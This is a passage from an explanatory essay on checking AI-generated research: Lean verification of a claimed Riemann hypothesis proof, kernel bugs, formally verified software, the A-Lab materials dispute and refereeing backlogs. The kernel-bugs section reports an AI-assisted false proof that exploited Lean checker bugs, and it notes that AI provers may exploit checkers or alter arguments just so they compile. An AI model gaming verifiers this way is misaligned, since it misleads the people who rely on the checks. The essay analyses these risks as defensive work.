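| The code proves that statement | A theorem with the right name but altered definitions | Two programs, comparator and a comparison mode of con-leche |
| The proof is valid | A false step that a faulty checker lets through | Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers |

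A matching name doesn't show that the right theorem was proved, because anyone can define "RiemannHypothesis" to mean 1 + 1 = 2 and then prove it. So volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and the two programs compared it with what Alpöge's code proved. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the other checks and logged them in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He confirmed that the Mathlib files behind the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. An author could otherwise cheat by adding a convenient axiom or by leaving a gap with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

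Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file might tamper with the kernel. The independent checkers therefore read an exported file of about 62 gigabytes, which lists definitions and proof steps but cannot run anything. One of them, Con-leche, accepted the file in 3 minutes and 15 seconds using 64 processor threads. Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November.

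The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with the latest release of Lean could not handle one of the proof's definitions, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche. The official kernel accepted all 175,187 files one by one on the first day, but Maier reports that its much slower check of the single exported file was still running on the morning of 22 November. By then several other checkers had accepted the whole export and none had rejected it, so the unfinished check left little doubt about the proof.

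### Bugs in the kernel

All this depends on the kernel being correct, and in July 2026 it wasn't. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has found an exception.

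*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains the bug that Kumar's proof exploited. Lean users can define new kinds of data with parameters, which are like blanks on a form. In some complicated definitions, the kernel discarded an unused parameter without checking it, so it could accept a definition with nonsense in that position. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "false", from which any statement follows. De Moura's team had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

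The proof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker that should have been a safeguard. It exploited an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed; the version used was a week old. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

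De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers him. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. This shows that two checkers often fail in different places, but not how often nanoda would catch an error in a real proof, because people had gone looking for those bugs.

An ordinary proof is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, because doing so requires bypassing Lean's usual front end and sending definitions straight to the kernel. But an AI might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem, and the exploit could go unnoticed among 17 million lines. Some of Alpöge's code skips the front-end checks, which left the kernels as the only safeguard. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean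 unless asked to.

Joachim Breitner answered the threat with con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under his close supervision. The proof interprets every Lean expression as a set and shows that whatever con-leche accepts is true of those sets. A contradiction can't be true of anything, so con-leche can't accept one. The proof covers both programming mistakes in the checker and possible flaws in Lean's logic.

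The proof still assumes that set theory is free of contradictions. Lean's logic is as safe as standard set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinity, exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, show that the two systems also prove exactly the same statements in a large part of mathematics that includes arithmetic. A contradiction there would also affect much of mathematics outside Lean.

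The compiler, the software that turns con-leche into a running program, could also have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes how Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A false theorem would have to get past both programs, which are unlikely to share a compiler bug.

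There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a bug in that kernel would matter only if the proof relied on it, and anyone can run the proof through other checkers.

### Reading the statement

No checker can tell whether a statement in Lean means what mathematicians think it means. For Alpöge's release, a person has to read about twenty lines, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through clause by clause. One clause leaves out the trivial zeros:

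`¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`

In words, s does not equal −2 × (n + 1) for any natural number n. Natural numbers in Lean start at 0, so the clause excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function equals zero at all of these, but none has a real part of ½. If someone forgot the clause, −2 would be a counterexample, so the hypothesis as written would be false and nobody could prove it.

A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone typed ℂ, the symbol for the complex numbers, instead of ℕ. Every s equals −2 × (n + 1) for some complex number n, so the clause would exclude every s. The theorem would then apply to no numbers, and every kernel would accept a proof a few lines long.

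Another clause requires that s is not 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.977 there. The first formal version of the hypothesis lacked this clause until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been trivially false. It isn't 0, so the clause makes no difference, but seeing the danger took knowledge of both number theory and Lean's conventions.

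Someone also has to read the definitions of the terms in a statement. Experts had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups (written it out in a form a computer can check), and the essential definitions take up about 5,600 lines of an AI-generated library. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that the list of groups has no gaps, since a gap would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, which would make the theorem easier to prove.

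People can also misjudge what a correct Lean file covers. Buzzard points out that for about 38 of the 290 results OpenAI released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did. When the site that published *The Twenty Lines* reviewed its 26 Lean files, six kernels accepted them all, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, according to *The Footprint Moved*.

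Even when the statement is right, the proof in Lean may differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An AI translating a paper into Lean succeeds if the result compiles, so it can change or repair the argument. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. The Lean theorem is no less certain as a result, but someone who studies the paper may be studying an argument that Lean has not checked.

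The people who can spot a bad definition probably learned much of that skill by writing mathematics in Lean themselves. AI now does most of that writing faster than they can, so formalisation may lose some of its value as training just when more statements need reading. The Next Web reports in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that Mathlib already has about 3,000 open submissions and does not accept reviews by AI.

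### The fall in cost

Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. In 2005 Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a week. Thomas Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 work-years.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof appeared in 1995, and Buzzard later received £1 million to spend five years formalising a version of it. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that Claude had formalised a complete proof in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

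The first attempt failed because dozens of AI agents lost track of what they had done. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which statements still need proofs. The Next Web estimated that the run's output would cost about $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Comparing that figure with Buzzard's grant is a little unfair, because he also promised to add to Mathlib and to write a guide to the modern proof for human readers. In *FLT* (2026), he writes that mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from Claude's work, since he was already 99.9 per cent sure of it. He thinks the work shows that AI will soon be able to formalise new research as it appears.

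On 8 September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", or stop being smooth, when an outside force pushes the fluid. The paper had 166 pages, and formalising it took 17 hours. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, John D. Cook guessed that a page of research takes 20 times as much work to formalise as a textbook page, so the paper would have taken 132,800 hours of human labour. He concluded that the cost had fallen by four orders of magnitude, but he compared hours of human work with elapsed time and left out the cost of OpenAI's computing, which was extensive. A commenter on his post put that cost at one to two million dollars, the price of roughly 10,000 hours of a mathematician's time. On those figures the saving is still large, since the formalisation cost about a thirteenth of what human labour would have.

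Smaller formalisation projects no longer need a laboratory's budget. Three researchers with personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

### Proofs about software

The same method can show that a program does what its specification requires. This used to take too much work for most software. The engineers who built and verified seL4, the core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on designing and writing the code. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

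Claude started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a library a huge number of varied inputs, but not every possible one, to see whether any crash it. Claude turned these tests into theorems covering every input up to a size limit, then proved them in about 180 million lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq, as OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The proofs are about the compiled program, so they don't depend on the compiler translating the source code correctly.

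The proofs depend on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. A faulty chip could still crash a verified program, and the proofs don't cover the different machine code that another type of processor would run. They also apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to 239 specific entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

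Most of the theorems establish only that the test program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An image library that always returned a blank picture could satisfy such a theorem. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, conforms to its published standard. This proof is much closer to what users need because it covers what the program does with their data.

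Lean-zip, a version of zlib that an AI converted to Lean, shows how easily a specification can omit something users need. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura presents its main theorem, that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that never made any file smaller would also satisfy this theorem.

Testers later ran lean-zip 105 million times and found no memory errors in the application's own code, according to a passage quoted in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026). They did find two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover. One was in the support software that every compiled Lean program relies on, where a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger a memory error. The other was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives. This code accepted whatever size a file declared for its contents, so an attacker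 could stop the program by declaring an enormous one (*who watches the watchers*, kirancodes.me).

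## Checking results that cannot be formally proved

Lean can check that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a powder conducts lithium or that a drug prevents strokes. Scientists check such claims about the world by repeating the experiment, looking for mistakes in the method, and asking whether the result is plausible given everything else they know. None of this gives certainty, because a second laboratory can repeat the first one's mistake and implausible results are sometimes right. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern that crystallographers considered physically impossible. They were hostile to the finding for several years, as Bisht and colleagues recount, but he eventually won a Nobel Prize for it.

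King points out that scientists have an advantage over people in business or politics because nature isn't trying to deceive them. But they can still misread it. For example, the measured electrical response of a battery material combines the resistance of the material itself, the boundaries between its grains, and the electrical contacts. Separating these takes experience that few researchers have written down.

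### Cheap and expensive checks

Some results are very cheap to check. Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, and anyone with a calculator can confirm that Euler was wrong. Most research is further down this rough ranking:

| Result | How to check it | Typical time |
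|---|---|---|
| A numerical counterexample | Do the arithmetic | Seconds |
| A faster program | Run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs | Minutes to days |
| A pattern in existing data | Rerun the analysis, then question its assumptions | Days to weeks |
| A new material | Make it again and measure it in more than one way | Weeks to months |
| A drug's long-term effect | Follow many patients, preferably assigned at random | Years |

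The slower checks also tend to be less conclusive. A failed attempt to make a material may only mean that the second laboratory used a different supplier. AI can speed up the search for results in every row, but it can't speed up a check that has to wait for patients to age. Computer simulation helps a little in the middle of the table. A standard calculation of whether a material is stable takes hours, but Bisht and colleagues note that it is only a proxy for what will happen in a furnace.

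### The A-Lab dispute

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reports that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, made 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted. The targets came from databases of computed crystal structures. Machine-learning models proposed recipes based on published ones, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software used X-ray diffraction to decide whether each attempt had worked.

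A crystal reflects X-rays strongly at particular angles, so each powder produces a pattern of peaks that chemists use to identify the compound. They propose a structure, calculate its pattern, and adjust the structure's details until the calculated pattern fits the measured one as well as possible. This procedure, Rietveld refinement, can't prove that the structure is right, because different structures can have nearly identical patterns.

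Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, soon objected on social media. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), published the following March. It found problems with 35 of the 36 compounds that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, and concluded that none of the laboratory's materials was new. Some compounds had several problems. In 18 cases, the calculated pattern fitted too badly to prove anything. In 24, the team had no evidence that it had made the predicted compound instead of a known, less orderly version. In eight, the team had fitted the pattern with a different structure from the one predicted. The team said in its paper that it did this where it suspected disorder, but the critics pointed out that most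 of the disordered versions were already known. The team had correctly identified three other compounds, but these were already in the standard database.

One example is Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted structure had magnesium and nickel atoms in a fixed arrangement, which would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern had no such peak. The metals were therefore probably scattered at random over the same positions, as in the mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. The spacing of the atoms supports this explanation. The crystal's repeating unit was 4.203 ångströms wide, compared to 4.214 for pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 for pure nickel oxide, which is about the width expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

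Other cases required different knowledge. Tin and antimony have almost the same number of electrons, so they are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Diffraction alone could not show whether A-Lab had made a compound with the two elements in an ordered arrangement or the randomly arranged version that chemists reported in the 1980s. For a potassium manganese oxide, the critics knew that a similar compound forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800 °C, and A-Lab had heated its sample to 1,000 °C.

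The critics had no access to the samples and had to extract the data from published graphs. But they had a good idea of which known compounds to suspect, and they habitually asked whether something ordinary could explain a pattern before accepting something new. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the software's refinements were at a "completely novice human level".

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data. He agreed that a person could do better refinements, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. In 2026, *Author Correction*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also re-analysed the patterns by hand, in work that reviewers assessed, and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes. The other four were inconclusive.

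These 36 are not the same set as the critics' 36, and the two sides also count differently. The corrected paper counts a compound as a success even if its atoms are partly disordered, because, it argues, the databases can't represent disorder. By that standard, many of the critics' 24 cases may well be successes. The critics were right to reject the headline claim of dozens of new materials, but the more modest claim that the robots usually made roughly what they set out to make still stands. It took more than two years to establish this about 17 days of work.

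### What laboratories changed

The Berkeley group has since replaced its identification software. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes the new program, which lists several explanations when a pattern is ambiguous and leaves the choice to experts or further measurements. *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, November 2026) reports using A-Lab to heat 1,035 pairs of common ingredients. The software made the first identification, but human experts confirmed the results and redid the refinement by hand when they disagreed with it. The team also released all the raw patterns, so future critics won't have to copy numbers off a graph to check the results.

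A-Lab now combines diffraction with a technique that identifies the elements in a sample, according to a conference abstract by Recatala Gomez (2026). The combination will catch some mistakes, but it would not have settled the Mg₃NiO₄ case, because the orderly and random versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. A survey, *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), recommends independent second measurements and separate counts of the compounds a laboratory attempts, reports and confirms.

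Even with better identification, readers still need to check the statistics. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a sister laboratory in which AI agents chose battery materials to make. Of the first 75 samples the agents proposed, one was both pure and conductive, compared with four of the last 75. This fourfold rise could easily be chance.

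Robots can also test rules that people already accept. Chemists have long used Tammann's rule, which says that two solids start to react at about two-thirds of the lower melting point. Nobody had tested it systematically until Walters and colleagues used robots to try a thousand pairs, which a person working by hand would probably never have done. Only 25 per cent of the pairs they could analyse had reacted at that temperature, though the experiment may have missed slow reactions because each sample spent just an hour at full heat.

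### What 200 audits can catch

Suppose researchers produce 1,000 results and 5 per cent of them, or 50, are wrong. Auditors have time to check 200, picked at random, and they notice 80 per cent of the errors they come across. Their sample will contain about 10 wrong results, so they catch 8, and 42 errors pass. If AI then raises output to 10,000 results with the same error rate, the same auditors still catch 8, but 492 pass. These figures are invented, but the formula behind them is general:

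errors caught = results audited × share that are wrong × share of errors noticed

The formula does not include the total number of results, so producing more results does not increase the number of errors caught. The table shows what happens if the auditors change their methods or lose some of their skill.

| 200 audits | Caught / passed, 1,000 results | Caught / passed, 10,000 results |
|---|---|---|
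| Random sample, 80% noticed | 8 / 42 | 8 / 492 |
| Random sample, 40% noticed | 4 / 46 | 4 / 496 |
| Sample three times as likely to be wrong, 80% noticed | 24 / 26 | 24 / 476 |
| Sample three times as likely to be wrong, 40% noticed | 12 / 38 | 12 / 488 |
| Automatic check catches 60% first, then random sample, 80% noticed | 33 / 17 | 303 / 197 |

Choosing suspicious results to audit triples the number of flawed results caught, but that is still a small share of the total when there are 10,000 results. The automatic check makes by far the largest difference because it covers every result. The table is based on the generous assumption that this check never raises a false alarm. If it also flagged 2 per cent of the sound results, 190 of the 490 flagged results would be sound, and the auditors would have time to examine only 200.

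Even with unlimited time, auditors could not bring the number of missed errors back to 42. If they checked all 10,000 results and noticed 80 per cent of the errors, they would still miss 100.

A loss of skill can be hard to see in these numbers. If auditors now miss half the errors they would once have caught, they report 4 problems instead of 8, and anyone who assumes their skill is unchanged will conclude that the research has become twice as reliable. One way to distinguish declining skill from improving research is to plant known errors among the results and count how many the auditors find.

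### Does delegation remove the people who can check it?

The auditors must have learned their skill somewhere, which leads to a worry that delegation destroys its own safeguard:

1. Checking research takes expertise.
2. People acquire that expertise by doing research.
3. Delegation means that people stop doing research.
4. Delegation therefore eventually leaves nobody who can check the results.

Checking often does take expertise, as it did in the A-Lab critique. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe another case, in which a complexity theorist had Gemini 3 Pro write up a theorem. The theorist noticed that the draft left out relevant earlier work and that one step relied on a false assumption. Someone without that background might have published a misleading paper. But checking Euler's counterexample takes no expertise, and noticing that a battery has stopped working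 takes very little. Software can also do some kinds of checking. The argument is therefore strongest for results in the lower half of the ranking, especially those whose failure would be slow or hard to notice.

People may not have to do research to learn to judge it. Pathologists don't need to perform colonoscopies to confirm whether a growth is an adenoma. Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the TEA laser, spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing their research. In a test published in 2006, he and a physicist gave written answers to the same questions about the field, and most of the physicists judging the answers couldn't tell who was the physicist. Critics can therefore learn a good deal without being makers. But Collins learned by talking to people who were building detectors, so his example doesn't show that a field could train critics after its last makers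 had retired. Conversation also may not teach someone to recognize a bad measurement.

The right kind of practice at checking might be enough, but the evidence so far on people who check with AI help isn't encouraging. Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues (2026) in which people judged whether claims were true. They did better while an AI was helping them, but their unaided accuracy did not detectably improve. The study had no comparison group without AI, and the task was much simpler than reviewing research.

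The claim that people stop doing research is the weakest part of the argument, at least for now. Emami and colleagues found that in most "AI scientist" systems, people only set the goal and judge the final output. But someone who repeats an experiment to check it is doing research. Palgrave and Schoop's team refined diffraction patterns much as they would have for their own compounds. People lose this practice only if they also delegate the checking, or if nobody will pay for checks that mostly confirm a model's results. Both could happen, but the loss would take decades, because someone who trains as a crystallographer today will be able to read a diffraction pattern for the rest of their career.

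### AI that checks AI

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 results in the audit example. If it noticed 80 per cent of the errors, it would miss 100. A second reviewer that was equally good but made unrelated mistakes would reduce this to 20. If the second reviewer missed exactly the same errors as the first, all 100 would remain.

Nobody knows where real models fall between these extremes, but they do seem to produce similar ideas. Bisht and colleagues gave about a hundred papers to 12 models from four companies and asked for new hypotheses to extend each paper. In materials science, answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar (0.64 on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning) as repeated answers from the same model (0.72). By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and asking ten different models raised this only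 to 3.6. The experiment did not compare the models' mistakes, which might still differ, but it would be unwise to count on that.

A-Lab had an early version of this problem. One set of models identified the compounds in a sample, and then an automatic refinement confirmed them. Because the refinement started from the structures the models had picked, agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it looked.

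AI agents may also be poor at revising their beliefs. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the records and revised a belief after contrary results in only 26 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better. A reviewer that relied too heavily on the published literature could reject a correct but surprising result, such as Shechtman's.

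AI reviewers therefore need to be tested against something other than another model's opinion. Walters and colleagues tested their model of reaction temperatures against 26 reactions that other experiments had tracked with X-rays during heating. After they removed every experiment on those pairs of reactants from the training data, the model's average error was 88 °C, compared with 131 °C for Tammann's rule. With those experiments left in, its measured error was only 75 °C, because the model had in effect seen some of the answers. For the same reason, an AI reviewer tested on errors already discussed online would look better than it is. New measurements and newly planted errors avoid this problem, but someone has to produce them.

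### When people trust the machine too much

A person who has the final say may still accept whatever the AI recommends. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments in the largest review of how people and AI perform together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. This can happen because people accept bad advice or because they overrule good advice. Margondai and colleagues consider automatic acceptance the main way such teams fail. They also warn that most of the experiments used simple systems that predate today's language models, and that the results varied enormously. The review is therefore a poor guide to how well a scientist and a current model would work together.

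Newer research is closer to the question but still indirect. Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing. This is weak evidence of harm, because people are not very good at reporting how hard they thought, and sensible people would check a reliable tool less often. Trattner cites better evidence from an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in which people became worse at telling true headlines from false ones when an imperfect language model gave them fact-checks.

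How a system presents its advice also matters. In an experiment by Liao and Sundar (2026), people trusted a misleading AI assistant less if they had a way to verify its answers, whether checking was required or optional. Trattner proposes a test in which people see the evidence and record their own judgment before they see the AI's verdict. A journal or laboratory could try this cheaply with its reviewers, and would also get a record of how often each was right without help.

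None of these experiments involved scientists reviewing AI-generated research. The closest thing to a field test is a later check of papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Emami and colleagues report that it found 100 invented citations in 51 papers from 2025. Anyone could have discovered these by searching for the titles. Reviewers, who already have far too much to read, may have missed them because they didn't check rather than because they trusted AI. A program could do this check, leaving reviewers more time for mistakes that require judgment.

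### Trusting colleagues

Scientists relied on work they couldn't check long before AI. The philosopher John Hardwig wrote about this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). According to *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (Almassi, 2007), Hardwig observed that he believed many things without having evidence for them himself. He could have gathered the evidence for some of them, but nobody has the time or ability to do so for all. Scientists are in the same position when they use results from another speciality. Hardwig thought that relying on an expert could be more rational than relying on one's own judgment. A chemist who accepts a model's analysis without being able to follow it may therefore seem to be doing nothing new.

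Scientists had good reasons to trust a colleague, however. The colleague had usually examined the evidence in person and would lose their reputation if caught making it up. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, argues that senior co-authors share responsibility when they blindly trust someone dishonest, and that scientists should therefore try to judge their colleagues' character as well as their competence. Other groups might also repeat the work. Bisht and colleagues doubt that asking more AI systems guards against mistakes as well as replication and public criticism do.

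A model has no career that a wrong result could damage, though the company that sells it could lose customers. Still, scientists can in one way have better grounds for trusting a model than a colleague, because they can test it on thousands of problems with known answers. People are rarely tested this way. But these tests only show how well the model handles similar problems, and researchers most want help with problems unlike any they have solved before.

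For those problems, trust still depends on somebody being able to examine the evidence, even if most people who use the result can't. Few readers of the A-Lab paper could have told whether a peak was missing at 21 degrees. They could reasonably rely on specialists, but only because some specialists could read the patterns and were willing to spend months on someone else's data.

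## Refereeing, explaining and absorbing a surplus of results

Chemists took more than two years to settle what A-Lab's robots had made in 17 days. Lean can check a proof much faster, but mathematicians still have to explain a new result, decide what it is good for and teach it to students.

### From a solved problem to a textbook

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) divides this work into five stages. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and asks what would go wrong if mathematicians pursued nothing else. They would produce a lot of wrong proofs, so they also need verification. Nobody may understand a proof even after it is verified, so somebody has to write it up clearly. Other mathematicians may ignore even a clear paper, so the community has to accept the result and start using it.

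| Stage | What it involves | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|
| Proof generation | Finding an argument | Ideas, and increasingly computing power |
| Verification | Establishing that the argument is correct | Referees' time, or a version in Lean |
| Exposition | Writing it so that others can follow | Authors who understand it |
| Publication | Editors, referees and then other mathematicians accepting it | Expert volunteers |
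| Canonicalization | Restating it in its best form and making it standard | Broad agreement, often over decades |

Canonicalization is needed because the first proof of a theorem is often clumsy, and the theorem itself may turn out to be a special case of something simpler. Students now learn calculus, for example, through a definition of limits that mathematicians reached well over a century after Newton. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. He adds that AI models owe their mathematical ability to it, since they learned from the textbooks it produced.

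If AI speeds up the production of results but not the refereeing, a backlog forms. Suppose a small field writes 100 papers a year and can referee them all. AI then raises output to 1,000, and the field doubles its refereeing to 200. After five years, 4,000 papers are waiting, which is twenty years of refereeing at that rate. If AI takes over the checking as well, the papers wait for someone to explain them instead. Tao calls this "proof indigestion" and expects it at every stage. It has already begun on a website that collects problems posed by Paul Erdős, where there are dozens of AI-generated proofs. No expert has volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted them have said they aren't qualified to.

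Mathematicians rarely had to choose between these stages before. Someone who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique in the process, and other people learned it, taught it to students and used it elsewhere. Counting solved problems was therefore a tolerable way to measure progress. Tao thinks AI will break this link, and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI companies gain most from results they can advertise, and a solved problem is much easier to advertise than a better textbook.

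The Jacobian conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open for over a century, shows that mathematicians can settle a question without understanding the answer. In July 2026 an AI model found a counterexample in three dimensions. Weinreich (2026) points out in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that anyone can check it by hand, but that it is much harder to see where it came from. Mathematicians had the answer first and then had to work out whether there was an idea behind it.

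### Proofs that read too smoothly

AI models write grammatical, tidy mathematics, but Tao complains that they often spend pages on trivial steps and too little space on the new part, and seldom relate the result to earlier work. This will probably improve. In the First Proof test, models available in May 2026 attempted ten unpublished research problems, and experts refereed the solutions for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one system wrote a solution that needed at most minor revisions.

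But Tao also thinks a proof can be too well written. When people find a step difficult, they tend to leave traces of it, such as an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation halfway through or an apology to the reader. Readers learn from these traces where to slow down, and Tao regards them as one of the main ways people in a field pass on tacit knowledge. A polished AI proof presents the hard steps and the routine ones in the same tone, so a student can read it to the end without noticing which step contains the idea.

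His example is his own copy of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought them out. This is one very gifted reader's memory, and we don't hear from the students who gave up on Bourgain. Still, it is consistent with the experiments in which learners gained more when they struggled with a problem first.

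Authors can also help by describing their false starts. A model could in principle do this better than a person, because a company can store every failed attempt. OpenAI has published very little of this material so far.

### 722 papers in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, the largest test yet of how fast mathematicians can absorb results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about three hours of the company's most expensive ChatGPT service. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this costs very roughly $100 to $1,000.

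By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solve 63 per cent of the problems and settle special cases of another 27 per cent. About a fifth of the results are counterexamples, but most are general proofs, which usually take longer to read. The most celebrated paper runs to 199 pages and makes partial progress towards the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians already knew that the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function have real parts between 0 and 1, and the paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that a person who had done this would get an instant Fields Medal.

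Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed three papers over a sign error and revised more than a dozen others within two days. That is a normal amount of correction for new research, as Leech and colleagues say. OpenAI had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts (42 per cent) in Lean. For the remaining manuscripts, more than 400 of them, readers had to rely on the model's argument or check it themselves. In notes quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that some of the results without a formal proof could have issues. Even the 42 per cent is slightly too high, because Buzzard later found that dozens of the Lean files did not state the paper's main theorem.

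The papers also depend on one another. One shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That paper is only 62 pages long, but it uses two other new results from the same release, so a referee has to check three papers to vouch for it.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the papers anyone has read in full. Neal McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs and confirmed that they were internally consistent, but he writes in *After the heroes* (2026) that he did not understand any of them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected signed comments from mathematicians, but its hosts asked for gut feelings, and few people can have read far in two or three days. Expertise helped some of them orient themselves quickly. In the solutions to two unrelated problems, Roman Sauer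 recognised one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. Someone who had never used the trick might need weeks to see that the two papers have anything in common.

Sauer could do this because he had spent years using the trick in his own research. A model could also search for such connections, but somebody would still have to judge which ones matter.

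OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so mathematicians have no record of what the model tried and abandoned for most of the papers. Alpöge's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November superseded the release's 199-page paper after 45 days. The paper's methods may still be useful, but a mathematician deciding what to study next month now has to guess whether a model will soon make that work redundant.

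### Why is the Riemann hypothesis true?

Yates (2026) notes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians usually take months to check a proof of something this important. The Lean community checked this one in a day. But Kevin Buzzard told The Register, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett).

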